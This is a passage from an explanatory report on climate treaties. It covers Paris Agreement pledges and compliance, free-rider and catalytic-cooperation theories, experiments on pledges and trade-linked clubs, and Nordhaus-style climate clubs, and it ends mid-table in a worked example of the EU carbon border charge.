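Each party must prepare a nationally determined contribution (NDC), its own plan for limiting emissions, and file a new one every five years. It chooses the size and form of its target. One country may promise an absolute cut, another a cut relative to the size of its economy, and a poor country may make part of its target conditional on foreign aid. Under Article 4 of the treaty (Centre for International Law, *2015 Paris Agreement*, 2015), each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". A party can also strengthen its pledge between deadlines.

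Every two years the parties also report their emissions and their progress towards their targets. Independent experts review the reports, and other governments can question the country concerned. Rich and poor countries follow the same rules, with some flexibility for those that lack staff or data. Under Kyoto, only countries with targets had to report in detail. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. 140 parties had submitted one and experts had reviewed 112 of them, according to a draft decision of November 2026, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). More than fifty parties had still not reported almost two years after the deadline, though the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.

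Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties carry out a global stocktake. It assesses only their collective progress, so it does not identify individual countries whose share is too small. The first stocktake ended in Dubai with a call on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels", and it was meant to inform the pledges due in 2025. The second ends in 2028.

A committee of twelve experts oversees compliance. It can open a case on its own initiative when a party has failed to file a pledge or a required report. It can then talk to the government, help it find money or advice, recommend a plan, and state publicly that the party has not done what the treaty requires. Article 15 requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee has no power to judge whether a target is ambitious enough or to act against a country that misses its target.

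### What is binding and what is not

The parties are legally obliged to follow the procedure but not to reach the targets they set. Whether a provision is binding often depends on its verb, because treaties use "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations.

| What parties do | Verb in the treaty | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| File a new pledge every five years | shall | Binding |
| Take measures at home that aim to meet the pledge | shall | Binding, but only as to effort |
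| Make each pledge go beyond the last | will | A firm expectation; lawyers disagree about its force |
| Meet the target in the pledge | none | Not binding |
| Report emissions and progress | shall | Binding |
| Take the lead with economy-wide cuts (rich countries) | should | Not binding |
| Provide money to developing countries (rich countries) | shall | Binding, but with no amount for each country |

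A dispute over the word "shall" nearly prevented the adoption of the Paris Agreement. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. The American delegation objected because a binding target would probably have needed Senate approval, which it would not have received. The secretariat changed the word to "should" and announced the change as a correction of a drafting error. President Barack Obama could then join without a Senate vote, which also meant that a later president could leave without one.

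In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had, finding that parties do not have complete freedom over the content of their pledges. Each party must act with due diligence, and its pledges must become more demanding over time and be capable of helping to meet the temperature goal. A state that falls short could be liable to others for the harm. Advisory opinions are not binding, but national courts can rely on them, and a domestic lawsuit may be a more serious threat to a government than the treaty's own committee.

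### Catalytic cooperation

Earlier theory treats climate change mainly as a free-rider problem. In *Catalytic Cooperation*, the political scientist Thomas Hale (2020) disputes this and names three features of climate policy that the standard account leaves out. Cutting emissions brings private benefits, such as cleaner air and smaller fuel imports, along with the public one. Countries differ in how much they want to act. Climate action also has increasing returns, meaning that action by some makes it cheaper or more attractive for those that follow. The working-paper version (Hale 2018) argues that under these conditions the main difficulty is getting somebody to start and then keeping the group growing, while credible commitments and the punishment of free riders matter less. Hale calls an institution "catalytic" if it works by shifting what its members want over time, and considers Paris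 the leading example.

A small example shows how the three features combine. Suppose five countries value switching to clean power, for their own reasons, at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Clean power costs 9 at first, and each country that adopts it lowers the cost by 2 for the next. The first country gains 1 by switching. The cost drops to 7, so the second switches too, and this continues until all five have switched without a treaty. If each adopter lowers the cost by only 1.2, the third country faces a cost of 6.6 for something it values at 6, so only the first two switch. If the first country never switches, none of the others do either, because the cost stays at 9 and the second country values the switch at only 8.

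This tipping point differs from the one in a club. Outsiders join because joining has become cheap, so members do not have to penalise anyone. Falling costs also help a country whether or not it joins.

Solar power is the strongest evidence for Hale's account. German subsidies created a large market for panels in the 2000s, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell by roughly nine tenths over the following decade. The UN climate chief, Stiell (2026), said in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, a statement after the 2026 climate conference, that renewables made up over 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide in the previous year. More than nine in ten new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do. But much of the fall in panel prices came before Paris, from national policies that no treaty required,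 so it supports Hale's account of the problem more than the agreement itself. Steel, cement and aviation are a harder test, since clean versions still cost more and bring users few private benefits.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reviewed the evidence for free-riding in climate politics and found it weak. They found that whether governments adopted climate policies depended mostly on domestic conflict between industries that stood to gain and industries that stood to lose. If that is right, a treaty does more good by strengthening the industries that stand to gain, for example with a regular deadline that forces a public debate, than by threatening the country as a whole.

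### The free-rider objection

Critics reply that a country that sets its own target will promise what it would have done anyway. In the example of a hundred equal countries, each of which loses by cutting emissions alone, each country's best pledge is zero. A new round of pledges five years later doesn't change this, because one country's higher pledge doesn't oblige any other to raise its own. The rule that each pledge must exceed the last can even make matters worse, because it gives a cautious government a reason to start low and leave room for later increases.

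Self-chosen targets are also hard to compare. A 40 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels and a 45 per cent cut in emissions per unit of economic output may be equally demanding, or one of them may require no effort. A government that suspects others of doing little can't easily check, which weakens the pressure that the reviews are supposed to create.

In a model by the economist Bård Harstad, countries cut emissions less when each makes its own pledge than when they bargain jointly, but more of them take part, because a country that has promised little gains little by leaving. Paris would then be the shallow but wide agreement that theorists expected, in place of Kyoto's narrow one. Whether it does more for the climate depends on whether the wider participation makes up for the smaller cuts, and on whether countries strengthen their pledges.

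### Laboratory tests of pledges

Economists have tested parts of this argument in games that volunteers play for real money. In a typical game, each member of a group receives a sum and decides how much of it to put in a common pot that benefits everyone.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an early experiment on pledges in 2012, using groups of ten students. The players could avert a heavy loss to the whole group if their contributions reached a threshold, and they exchanged non-binding pledges before contributing. When they knew the exact threshold, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it fell within a range, they still made pledges but contributed far too little. A known threshold makes each player's contribution indispensable. Without an exact threshold, which climate scientists cannot supply, each player can hope that the group will manage with slightly less.

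In 2016 the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether review increases contributions. Students in small groups chose a collective target, pledged individual amounts, and then decided how much to give. In some groups, the players also assessed one another's pledges or contributions. These groups set higher targets and pledged more, but gave barely more than the others. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that review is more likely to affect what countries say than what they do.

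In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) compared three kinds of commitment in an experiment. Players had different costs and benefits and could decline to take part. Groups negotiated individual commitments, a uniform minimum contribution, or a common commitment tailored to each player's situation. The experiment also varied whether commitments were binding. The uniform commitment produced more cooperation than either alternative.

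Simple arithmetic explains much of the advantage of a common commitment over individual pledges. Suppose five players share a pot, and each euro contributed returns 40 cents to every player. A player who raises an individual pledge by one euro gets back 40 cents and loses 60. If the group raises a common commitment by one euro, each player pays one euro and receives two, because agreeing to give more makes the others give more as well. A player who gets only 15 cents from each euro would receive 75 cents and lose 25, so a uniform rule can still leave some members reluctant. Governments have found it much harder to agree on a common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, than students have in an hour-long game.

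Unlike states, students in these experiments also spend money the experimenter has just given them, answer to no voters or industries, and will probably never meet the other players again. Experienced officials may bargain differently from students. Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years of experience. In their game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. These professionals rejected low offers more often than students did. This suggests that real negotiators care at least as much about fairness as students do, but it gives no reason to think they would give more to a common pot.

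The games also leave out the process that Hale describes, because no player's contribution makes the next one cheaper. Pledges and review alone seem unable to overcome free-riding, and the games are a good test of that, but they don't test whether falling costs can make free-riding less tempting.

### Late pledges, and few stricter ones

The latest round of pledges was due in February 2025, and only 13 parties filed on time. By September, 64 had submitted or announced one, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on that year's UN Environment Programme report. Mongabay-India's *As global emissions start to drop UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) reports that the number reached 113 by 9 November, the day before the annual climate conference opened in Brazil. By 18 November 2026, it was 167 out of 194, according to the draft decision. Most countries therefore carried out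 the binding part of the deal, but many did so a year or more late.

The pledges show little of the expected deepening. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* finds that the new targets, mostly for 2035, do not require emissions to fall faster each year than the 2030 targets did. The parties could also have tightened their 2030 targets, but Carbon Brief reports that only 13 countries, together responsible for less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had done so by September 2025.

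Some pledges are more encouraging. In 2015 the European Union pledged to cut its emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and in 2020 it raised that target to 55 per cent. In September 2025 China pledged to cut its emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute reduction, though a modest one. But Rogelj (2026) observes that the countries on course to meet their targets have typically set weak ones, above the level their emissions are already heading towards.

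The parties tried to respond together in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The draft decision urged countries without a new pledge to file one as soon as possible and asked the others to try to exceed theirs. Like most UN climate decisions, it needed consensus, which the parties did not reach. Stiell called the end of the conference "confronting" but pointed to narrower decisions the parties had adopted on adaptation and technology.

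### Emissions and warming

UNEP compares the pledges with the cuts that would meet the temperature goal and calls the difference the emissions gap. The table uses UNEP's 2026 figures, from the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). All cuts are relative to 2025 emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
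| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it | 18% | 45% |

Even if countries also carry out the parts of their pledges that depend on foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. UNEP now says the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by a substantial margin, and can only limit how far and for how long. A separate UN analysis of the 154 pledges received by August 2026 puts the cut by 2035 at 6 per cent from 2019 levels, or 9 per cent with the aid-dependent parts, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

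UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, so keeping the pledges would prevent only 0.2°C of warming. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put warming under the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. The estimate rose because of the American withdrawal and because UNEP revised its figures for past emissions, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

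UN officials prefer a longer comparison. Stiell says the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN climate cooperation. In November 2025, his office's *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update* compared a projected cut in emissions of about 12 per cent by 2035 with the rise of 20 to 48 per cent that it said forecasters had expected before Paris. According to a footnote, that range comes from three scenarios with little or no climate policy. The highest assumes a huge expansion of coal that many researchers now think unlikely. The comparison also sets promises against forecasts, and counts everything that has changed since Paris, including cheaper solar panels, as an effect of the treaty. Paris has probably lowered expected warming, but nobody has shown by how much.

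World emissions have not clearly started to fall. They grew by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, about half the earlier rate, and fell very slightly in 2025. The drop came from forests and land use, where emissions vary a lot from year to year, while carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still increased. Over the decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, and 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

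### The American exits

President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Parties could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and notice took another year to take effect, so the United States did not formally leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden, who won that election, applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again in February 2021, after 107 days outside. It did not have to negotiate its return because each member sets its own target.

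Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, and this time the exit took only a year. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), and a separate withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention is due in 2027. Leaving the convention could slow a return to the Paris Agreement, since only parties to the convention can belong to it. ABC News reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. UNEP's lead author expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century.

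No other party seems to have followed the United States out either time. Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed outside, joined in the months after Trump's first announcement. Jair Bolsonaro threatened to withdraw Brazil while he was running for president in 2018, but did not do so in office. This counts against the simplest free-rider model, in which the departure of a very large member should lead others to reconsider. When Canada left Kyoto, it cited the absence of the largest emitters. But a government has much less reason to leave Paris, because it can stay and promise less.

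Argentina shows how easily a country can weaken its pledge. Its president, Javier Milei, called his delegation home from the 2024 climate conference, and his government talked of leaving the agreement. Argentina stayed, and in 2026 it filed a new pledge after what Avramow's *Falta de ambición* (2026) describes as a two-year delay. Its previous pledge had capped net emissions in 2030 at 349 million tonnes. The new one allows 375 million in both 2030 and 2035, according to Enerdata's *Argentina's NDC 3.0 caps net emissions at 375 MtCO2eq* (2026). The treaty provides that each pledge will go beyond the last, but the compliance committee cannot reject a weaker one.

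## Climate clubs in models and experiments, 2015 to 2025

In January 2015, Nordhaus proposed a climate club that would penalise countries for staying out. Each member would keep its carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. No group of countries has tried this, so the evidence comes from economic models and laboratory games. In several models, a penalty can hold a large club together at a moderate carbon price, but the results differ on whether a small club could grow into a large one.

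### Nordhaus's model

Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, as the European Union's border charge now does for certain goods. Nordhaus expected little from such charges, because they miss the emissions from whatever a country does not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so charges on its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff ignores the carbon content of each product because it is meant to make countries join, and a country that stays out does damage through all its emissions, not only those from its exports.

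His model divides the world into fifteen regions, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. Each region considers only its own income, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage it avoids and the effect of tariffs. The social cost of carbon is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If this is $25, about $4 falls on the United States, so an American government that considered only its own country would set a carbon price of $4.

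A club counts as stable in this model only if it would keep the same members even when groups of regions can join or leave together. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent, and always set the club's price equal to the social cost of carbon. The table shows how many regions joined in some of the 44 combinations.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
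|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

High carbon prices fail because they raise the cost of joining the club but not the tariff penalty for staying out. A region that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage has to raise its own carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join a club with a $25 price, and from $10 to $100 to join one with a $100 price. Each further cut in emissions also costs more than the last. With medium tariffs, a club with a $100 price achieved a lower average carbon price worldwide than one with a $50 price, because so many regions stayed out.

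In one of Nordhaus's examples, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4 per cent, and all rich countries except the United States have joined. Without the tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With it, the United States would gain $44.1 billion. Joining would spare it $15.6 billion in trade losses and bring it $36.7 billion because it could tax imports from the remaining outsiders. When a large buyer taxes imports, the price foreign sellers receive falls, so foreigners pay part of the tax. Much of the club's attraction is therefore the right to charge tariffs without retaliation, and that attraction disappears once everyone has joined.

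### How a penalty creates a tipping point

In the earlier example of a hundred equal countries, the coalition stops at three because joining costs any further country a net 1.5 (2.5 for abating, less its own benefit of 1). Now let each member impose a loss of 0.1 on each outsider, at no cost to itself. If there are *m* members, an outsider loses 0.1*m*, so it gains by joining when

0.1*m* > 1.5, or *m* > 15.

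Once a club has sixteen members, every outsider gains by joining. Each new member raises the penalty on the countries still outside, so the club grows until all hundred are in. In a club of fifteen, a country that leaves saves 1.5 and faces penalties totaling only 1.4 from the other fourteen members, so members leave until three remain.

Suppose instead that each penalty also costs the member that imposes it 0.1, because its imports become dearer or the outsider retaliates. A country that joins escapes the members' penalties but starts a trade conflict with the other 99 − *m* outsiders. It gains by joining when

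0.1*m* > 1.5 + 0.1(99 − *m*), or *m* > 57.

The tipping point rises from 16 members to 58.

| Members already in | Gain from joining, no penalty | Penalty hurts outsiders only | Penalty hurts both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −10.8 |
| 15 | −1.5 | 0 | −8.4 |
| 16 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −8.2 |
| 57 | −1.5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 58 | −1.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 99 | −1.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

A club of three would have no reason to impose such penalties, since each member would lose 9.7 in trade with the other 97 countries and gain only 0.5 from the club's abatement. But if members profit from their tariffs, the club may have no tipping point. With a profit of 0.02 per outsider, a single country could collect 1.98 from the other 99, more than the 1.5 it loses by abating alone. The regions in Nordhaus's model are in a similar position. The United States, for example, would gain $23 billion a year as the only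 member of a club with a 2 per cent tariff.

Nordhaus's computer procedure makes it easier for a club to start. It picks groups of regions at random and lets them join or leave the club together if all of them gain. In the example of a hundred countries, thirteen outsiders could join a club of three together, bringing it to sixteen, whereas the club would stay at three if governments decided one at a time. He leaves open whether a real club would begin with a grand conference or with a few countries that invite others.

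### The EU, the United States and China as founders

In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) compared a climate club with ordinary carbon border taxes and let countries outside the club retaliate. Their model uses 2014 data and covers nineteen countries and regions and eighteen industries. They set the social cost of carbon at $156 and inferred how much each government cares about the climate from the environmental taxes it already charged.

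If each government set the carbon tax that was best for its own population, world emissions would fall by 5.4 per cent. The best possible border taxes would cut the remaining emissions by a further 1.3 per cent. A worldwide tax at the full social cost of carbon would cut emissions by 41 per cent, so border taxes would close about 3 per cent of the gap between the national taxes and the worldwide one.

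Border taxes do so little partly because industries with little trade produce over 80 per cent of the world's emissions from production. In the model, the tax also depends on the average emissions of a foreign industry, so a single firm cannot reduce its bill by cutting its own emissions. (The EU's charge uses a firm's own emissions where possible.) And when taxed industries burn less fuel, its price falls and countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia burn more.

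A climate club threatens outsiders with trade taxes. The founders charge all outsiders the tariffs that benefit the founders most, and each outsider compares the cost of adopting the club's carbon price with the cost of a trade war against the club's members. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join.

| Founders | Highest carbon price that every country accepts | Cut in world emissions |
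|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

When the EU and the United States begin at $53, the club takes six rounds to fill. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with the founders. Japan and Mexico join in the fourth round, China in the fifth, and India and Australia in the last. Each country that joins makes staying out worse for those still outside, as in the Zollverein.

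Real countries trade more with some partners than with others, which may explain how the EU can succeed as sole founder with only about a quarter of the world's output, even though the tipping point is 58 countries in a hundred. When the club and the countries outside it both use tariffs, an outsider has to choose which of its partners to face tariffs from. One that trades mostly with the EU may join the club even while most of the world is outside it.

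The penalties are also much heavier than Nordhaus's, equivalent to a median tariff of about 17 per cent on goods other than energy, while his highest tariff was 10 per cent. The rounds are steps in a calculation, not years. The model requires the founders to be better off once everyone has joined, but does not count what they would lose in trade wars while waiting for others to join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour checked that no country would leave the completed club on its own. To rule out other outcomes, they also had to assume that leaving a larger club would do more damage to a country's reputation.

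### Clubs that begin with a few enthusiasts

Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, simulated clubs that grow by offering rewards. Members trade with one another on better terms, and each must spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP on cutting emissions. The founders are enthusiasts who accept this cost at the start and leave only if the club ends up making them worse off than having no club. The model has 141 actors, counting the EU as one, and those that are not founders join when their own benefits exceed the cost. The trade benefit increases with the combined GDP of the other members, so when one actor joins, several more may follow.

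Members can also make conditional commitments, promising to cut their emissions further if a particular outsider joins. These extra cuts need not leave them worse off, because the newcomer's cuts reduce the climate damage they suffer.

The table shows the share of world emissions that the club ends up covering. With the smaller trade benefit, a club of just the United States and the EU would raise each member's GDP by about 0.3 per cent, roughly what economists expected from a proposed transatlantic trade agreement. The larger benefit is twice as big.

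| Founders | Smaller benefit | Smaller benefit and conditional commitments | Larger benefit | Larger benefit and conditional commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| United States | 41% | 47% | 47% | 77% |
| EU | 36% | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| United States and EU | 50% | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| Thirty most vulnerable countries | 30% | 44% | 30% | 80% |

All these clubs collapsed when they had neither trade benefits nor conditional commitments. China was much more useful as a recruit than as a founder. Because it emits so much and is vulnerable enough to climate change, it benefits considerably from its own cuts, so a small reward is enough to make it join. The thirty most vulnerable countries produce only 3 per cent of world emissions, and China was the only country they could attract without conditional commitments.

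These results are optimistic in several ways. Hovi and colleagues assume that no polluting activity moves to non-members and that everyone keeps their promises. When they halved the assumed climate damage, little cooperation remained unless the trade benefit was large. Some agreements between China and the United States or India also failed when they added the political cost of past military disputes.

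### Would people choose to link trade to a public good?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that tariffs were already low, so a club could hurt outsiders more by raising tariffs than it could help members by lowering them further. They tested in a laboratory whether people would threaten outsiders with higher tariffs and whether the threat would work.

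Students at two German universities played in groups of five. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute to a public good or a black card to keep the money. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. In the unlinked game, players received their trade income whatever they did, and a black card always paid more. In the linked game, players earned trade income only with others who chose the same colour. When trade was worth a lot, contributing paid more if at least three of the other four players contributed, but when trade was worth less, contributing paid more only if all four did.

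After five rounds of the unlinked game, the groups voted on which game to play for the next five, and they repeated this three times. Under a unilateral rule, one vote was enough to link the two issues, and everyone could then play either card. Under a multilateral rule, linking required three votes when trade was worth a lot and four when it was worth less, and anyone who voted for it had to contribute. Twenty groups played each version.

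| Voting rule | Trade worth a lot | Trade worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 19 groups linked at least once; 15 cooperated well and 4 failed | All 20 linked at least once; fewer than half cooperated well |
| Multilateral | 19 linked at least once; almost all cooperated well | 15 linked at least once and cooperated well |

Groups were slower to link under the multilateral rule, but their support for linking grew, while support under the unilateral rule wavered. Groups under the multilateral rule also earned more, especially when trade was worth less. In the published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries that link the issues unilaterally cannot rely on reaching the better outcome, even in the best case.

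The multilateral rule works like an entry-into-force threshold set at the tipping point, so a player who votes for the link loses nothing if too few others do. The Montreal Protocol likewise combined its trade ban with a threshold. A climate club could do the same by charging no tariffs until enough countries had ratified, which would protect its first signatories from a costly trade war. But such a club would not really start small, because its rules would have no effect until it was large.

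### Objections to trade penalties

In Nordhaus's climate club, governments agree in advance to prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg answer that nobody would believe such a promise, because a country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest that a club could survive retaliation if its founders were large and their tariffs high. But the founders would risk a trade war, which would hurt both sides if outsiders did not give in.

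The club would also conflict with trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat one another equally on tariffs. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff breaks this rule and would rather amend the law openly than stretch an exception. Hovi and colleagues doubt that all WTO members would agree to an amendment, since clubs are needed because countries disagree about the climate. They mention two alternatives to an amendment, an exception for conserving natural resources and the rules that permit regional trade agreements. The regional trade rules suit a club that rewards its members better than one that penalises outsiders, because they generally forbid raising barriers against non-members.

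A uniform tariff treats a poor exporter with small emissions the same as a rich polluter. Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they reached middle income, but this would not help a middle-income country that depends on coal. South Africa joined in only 45 per cent of the combinations with a tariff, the lowest share of any region. With a social cost of carbon of $25, it would prefer a carbon price of $9, while the EU would prefer $38.

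Compensation could help such countries, but Nordhaus excludes it because he thinks it would make the club unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Two countries can then overturn any new division in the same way. The Montreal Protocol's fund has paid developing countries for decades without breaking up the treaty, although a climate club would need far larger sums.

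In *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026) find that one country's carbon tax shifts costs onto consumers elsewhere, even without a tariff. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that national carbon taxes alone reduce real consumption in Africa by 0.1 per cent, and that adding border taxes increases the loss to 1.2 per cent. Those border taxes include ordinary tariffs set for national advantage, so a border tax on carbon alone would probably do less harm.

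Governments might also fail to carry out the threat, as Barrett had warned in 2008. Nordhaus replies that a small tariff benefits the country that charges it, but this holds only if the other side does not retaliate. Hovi and colleagues point to American and European sanctions on Russia as evidence that governments will accept trade losses for an important enough purpose. Those governments were responding to a security crisis, though, and might be less willing to penalise a friendly country over its carbon price. In Barrett and Dannenberg's multilateral game, players who voted for the link had to contribute for the next five rounds, whereas a new government can drop a tariff or leave a treaty.

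## Climate coalitions in operation, 2017 to 2026

Governments have set up several climate coalitions since 2017, but none has both features of Nordhaus's model, a common carbon price and a tariff on every country that stays out. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, under a law it passed without first recruiting partners. The other coalitions impose no cost on outsiders.

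| Coalition | Founders | Members in late 2026 | What binds members | What outsiders lose | Did it widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powering Past Coal Alliance | Britain and Canada, 2017 | About 60 national governments | A public declaration | Nothing | Yes, mostly among countries that use little coal |
| Climate Club | G7, 2022 | More than 40 governments | Voluntary terms of reference | Nothing | Yes, after the founders gave up a common price |
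| EU–US steel and aluminium arrangement | EU and United States, 2021 | None | Never agreed | Would have paid higher tariffs | No |
| EU carbon border charge | EU, 2023 | 27 EU states, plus four countries in or linked to the EU carbon market | EU law | The cost of the carbon in six kinds of goods | Britain is negotiating a link |
| Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets | Brazil, China and the EU, 2025 | 13 | Voluntary terms of reference | Nothing | Yes, slowly |

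### Promises to give up coal

Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance in November 2017. Members promise to build no new coal power stations without carbon capture and to close the existing ones. The founding declaration gives 2030 as the date for rich countries and 2050 for the rest. The declaration is not a treaty, so a government that misses its date risks only damage to its reputation.

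The Powering Past Coal Alliance began with about twenty countries and now has about sixty, along with cities, regions and companies. But China and India, which together burn about two thirds of the world's coal, have not joined. Jessica Jewell and colleagues found in 2019 that the early members were mostly wealthy, well-governed countries with little coal power and ageing plants. The early closures they had promised would avoid about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were likely to emit.

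In 2023 Stephen Bi, Nico Bauer and Jewell simulated the alliance's growth and put the chance of every country joining at less than 5 per cent. They also found a risk of leakage inside the alliance, because the promise covers only electricity. When power stations stop buying coal, it becomes cheaper for steelworks and other users in the same countries, and they may burn more of it.

South Korea, which has a large coal fleet, joined in November 2025. Its new government had already promised to end coal power by 2040, so joining probably confirmed a change of policy more than it caused one.

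### A climate club without a carbon price

In 2021, Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, promoted a climate club. That August, the German government proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price and common border measures against outsiders, much as Nordhaus had recommended. The G7 countries had dropped both ideas by December 2022, when they agreed on the club's terms of reference. The United States had no national carbon price, and its main climate law, passed that summer, relied on subsidies. Many developing countries regarded carbon tariffs as protectionism.

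The Climate Club that opened fully in December 2023 is a forum on cutting industrial emissions, with Germany and Chile as its first chairs. Its members compare methods of measuring emissions from steel and cement, work on common definitions of low-emission products, and put developing countries in touch with donors. It had 36 members at its launch and has since grown to more than 40. The founders had weakened the rules before they invited anyone else, which left little for new members to weaken further. Its technical work may still be useful, since governments need an agreed way to count the carbon in a tonne of steel before they can charge for it.

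### What the EU and the United States could not agree on steel

The EU and the United States came closer to a club with tariffs, but only for steel and aluminium. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security, and the EU retaliated. In October 2021 the two sides suspended most of these measures and set a two-year deadline for negotiating a Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminium. It would restrict imports of metal made with high emissions or by subsidised mills that produced more than the market needed. The restriction on subsidised mills was aimed mainly at China. Other countries could join the arrangement later.

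In late 2022, American officials proposed that members charge outsiders a tariff that rose with the emissions from making the metal, and trade with each other on better terms. This would have suited American mills, most of which melt scrap in electric furnaces and emit relatively little. The EU thought that charging outsiders more than members for equally dirty steel would break WTO rules. It also wanted the United States to abolish the 2018 tariffs permanently. The United States wanted its exporters exempted from the EU's planned border charge, but the EU refused because American producers paid no national carbon price.

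Each side wanted the other to join a system it had already designed for itself. The two sides missed the October 2023 deadline and extended the truce. In March 2025 Trump, back in office, restored a 25 per cent tariff on steel and aluminium from all countries, and in June he doubled it for most countries.

### How the EU's border charge works

Heavy industry in the EU must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies trade these allowances on the EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System. The EU has given industry many of its allowances free to keep factories from moving abroad. It plans to replace this protection with the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). As free allowances decline, importers pay for more of the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

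From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers had to report these emissions but did not have to pay for them. Goods imported since 1 January 2026 carry a charge, which importers pay by buying one certificate per tonne of emissions. The certificate price follows the average auction price of EU allowances, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*, 2026) and €82.32 for the third (Crane, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, 2026). Silva (2026) reports in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* that the Commission will not start selling certificates until 1 February 2027, so importers have not yet paid any of the money they have owed since January 2026.

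Suppose a company imported 1,000 tonnes of steel in August 2026 from a foreign mill that emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The EU's benchmark for this steel, which determines how many free allowances a European mill receives, is 1.4 tonnes in this example. European mills still receive free allowances for 97.5 per cent of the benchmark in 2026, so the importer gets the same relief. The foreign mill has paid €8,000 in carbon costs at home for this steel, and the average certificate price for the year is €80.

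| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the steel | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 tonnes |
| Relief matching European free allowances | 1,000 × 1.4 × 97.5% | 1,365 tonnes |
| Certificates needed before the deduction | 2,000 − 1,365 | 635 |
| Deduction for the carbon price paid abroad | €8,000 ÷ €80 | 100 |
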